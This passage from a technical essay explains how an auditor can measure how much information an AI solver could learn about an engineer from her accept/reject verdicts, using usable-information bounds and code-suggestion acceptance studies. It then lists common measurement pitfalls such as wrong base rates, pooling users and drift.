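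Xu and colleagues prove that adding predictors to $\mathcal V$ never raises the lowest achievable log loss. For a yes-or-no answer, the loss without $X$ already equals the entropy of the acceptance rate, provided that $\mathcal V$ includes a constant guess at that rate. Adding predictors therefore never lowers the usable information. Apart from sampling error, the reduction in loss from the auditor's predictor is a lower limit on the reduction a better predictor could achieve, and the solver may be a better predictor.

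Jiang and colleagues also gave the same inputs to a general language model and asked it to predict each verdict on the code suggestions. It was right 86.4% of the time, which is worse than always predicting rejection, and it identified only 4% of the acceptances. An auditor who had used only this model would have wrongly concluded that the programmers' verdicts revealed almost nothing.

For this test to work, the auditor also has to score the predictor's probabilities, not just its yes-or-no answers. Jiang and colleagues report an average loss for their network of 0.368 in natural units, or 0.53 bits, which is worse than the 0.46 bits from always predicting the acceptance rate. They seem to have scored each yes or no as a near-certain prediction, so every mistake added a loss of about 20 bits.

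The auditor should therefore try several predictors, including one that is at least as capable as the solver and was trained on the same kind of data. If the solver was trained on human writing, the predictor should be too. Choosing the best of many predictors on the same held-out answers would favour one that got lucky, so the auditor should reserve a final part of the record to test only the chosen predictor.

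Xu and colleagues also prove a margin of error for estimates of usable information. The margin grows with the variety of predictors allowed, and it is too wide to be useful for a record this short. With 500 answers and probabilities kept between 2% and 98%, one part of the margin alone is 1.2 bits, and a yes-or-no answer can carry at most 1 bit.

### Four common mistakes

One mistake is to compare the predictor with the wrong acceptance rate. If the auditor assumes 50% when the engineer accepts 30%, a predictor that has learned only her rate appears to save 0.12 bits per answer, or about 60 bits a month. The auditor can detect this mistake by checking whether a constant guess at her true rate appears to save anything. Changing the mix of answers can also inflate the apparent saving. Jiang and colleagues also tested their network on a set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections, where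 its errors imply a saving of about 0.63 bits, twice the figure for the real mix.

The auditor may also give the predictor less than the solver receives, such as the verdicts without the response times. To find such side channels, the auditor can add the log's other fields one at a time and see if the saving rises. This test can't detect a field that reveals something about the engineer without helping to predict her verdicts, such as a typed reason that mentions her manager, so the firm still has to list every field.

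Pooling users can make the saving look too large. Suppose one engineer accepts 90% of brackets and another accepts 10%. Their pooled rate is 50%, and a predictor based only on who is answering saves 0.53 bits per answer. The solver learns each engineer's strictness only once, so multiplying 0.53 by 500 would count it hundreds of times. If the saving collapses when the auditor compares each engineer with her own rate, pooling had inflated it. The figure for Jiang and colleagues' network probably includes some of this effect.

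How the auditor splits the record into training and test data matters for a similar reason. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) trained a predictor on some programmers and tested it on others. Without information about the programmer's state of mind, it was right only 61.9% of the time. This kind of test measures what the solver could predict about a new employee, but it would understate what the solver could learn about someone who has used it for months.

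Finally, the engineer's standard may change. If she accepted 45% of brackets in the training period and 30% in the test period, guessing at the old rate gives a loss of 0.95 bits per answer, compared with 0.88 for guessing at the new rate, and a predictor trained on the old answers can do worse than a constant guess. A saving that shrinks from week to week is a sign of this change. Splitting the record at random hides it, because the predictor then trains on other answers from the same days. A random split is suitable for a solver that updates after every verdict, but it overstates how well a solver that gets its answers once a month could predict.

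The solver can also cause such a shift. In the code-suggestion data, the version of the programmer's software was the most useful single input, and people accepted fewer suggestions in newer versions. The company attributed this to the underlying model becoming outdated as programming libraries changed. The programmers' tastes may have stayed the same while the suggestions got worse. A new version of the bracket designer could change the engineer's acceptance rate in the same way, so the auditor should repeat the test after each release.
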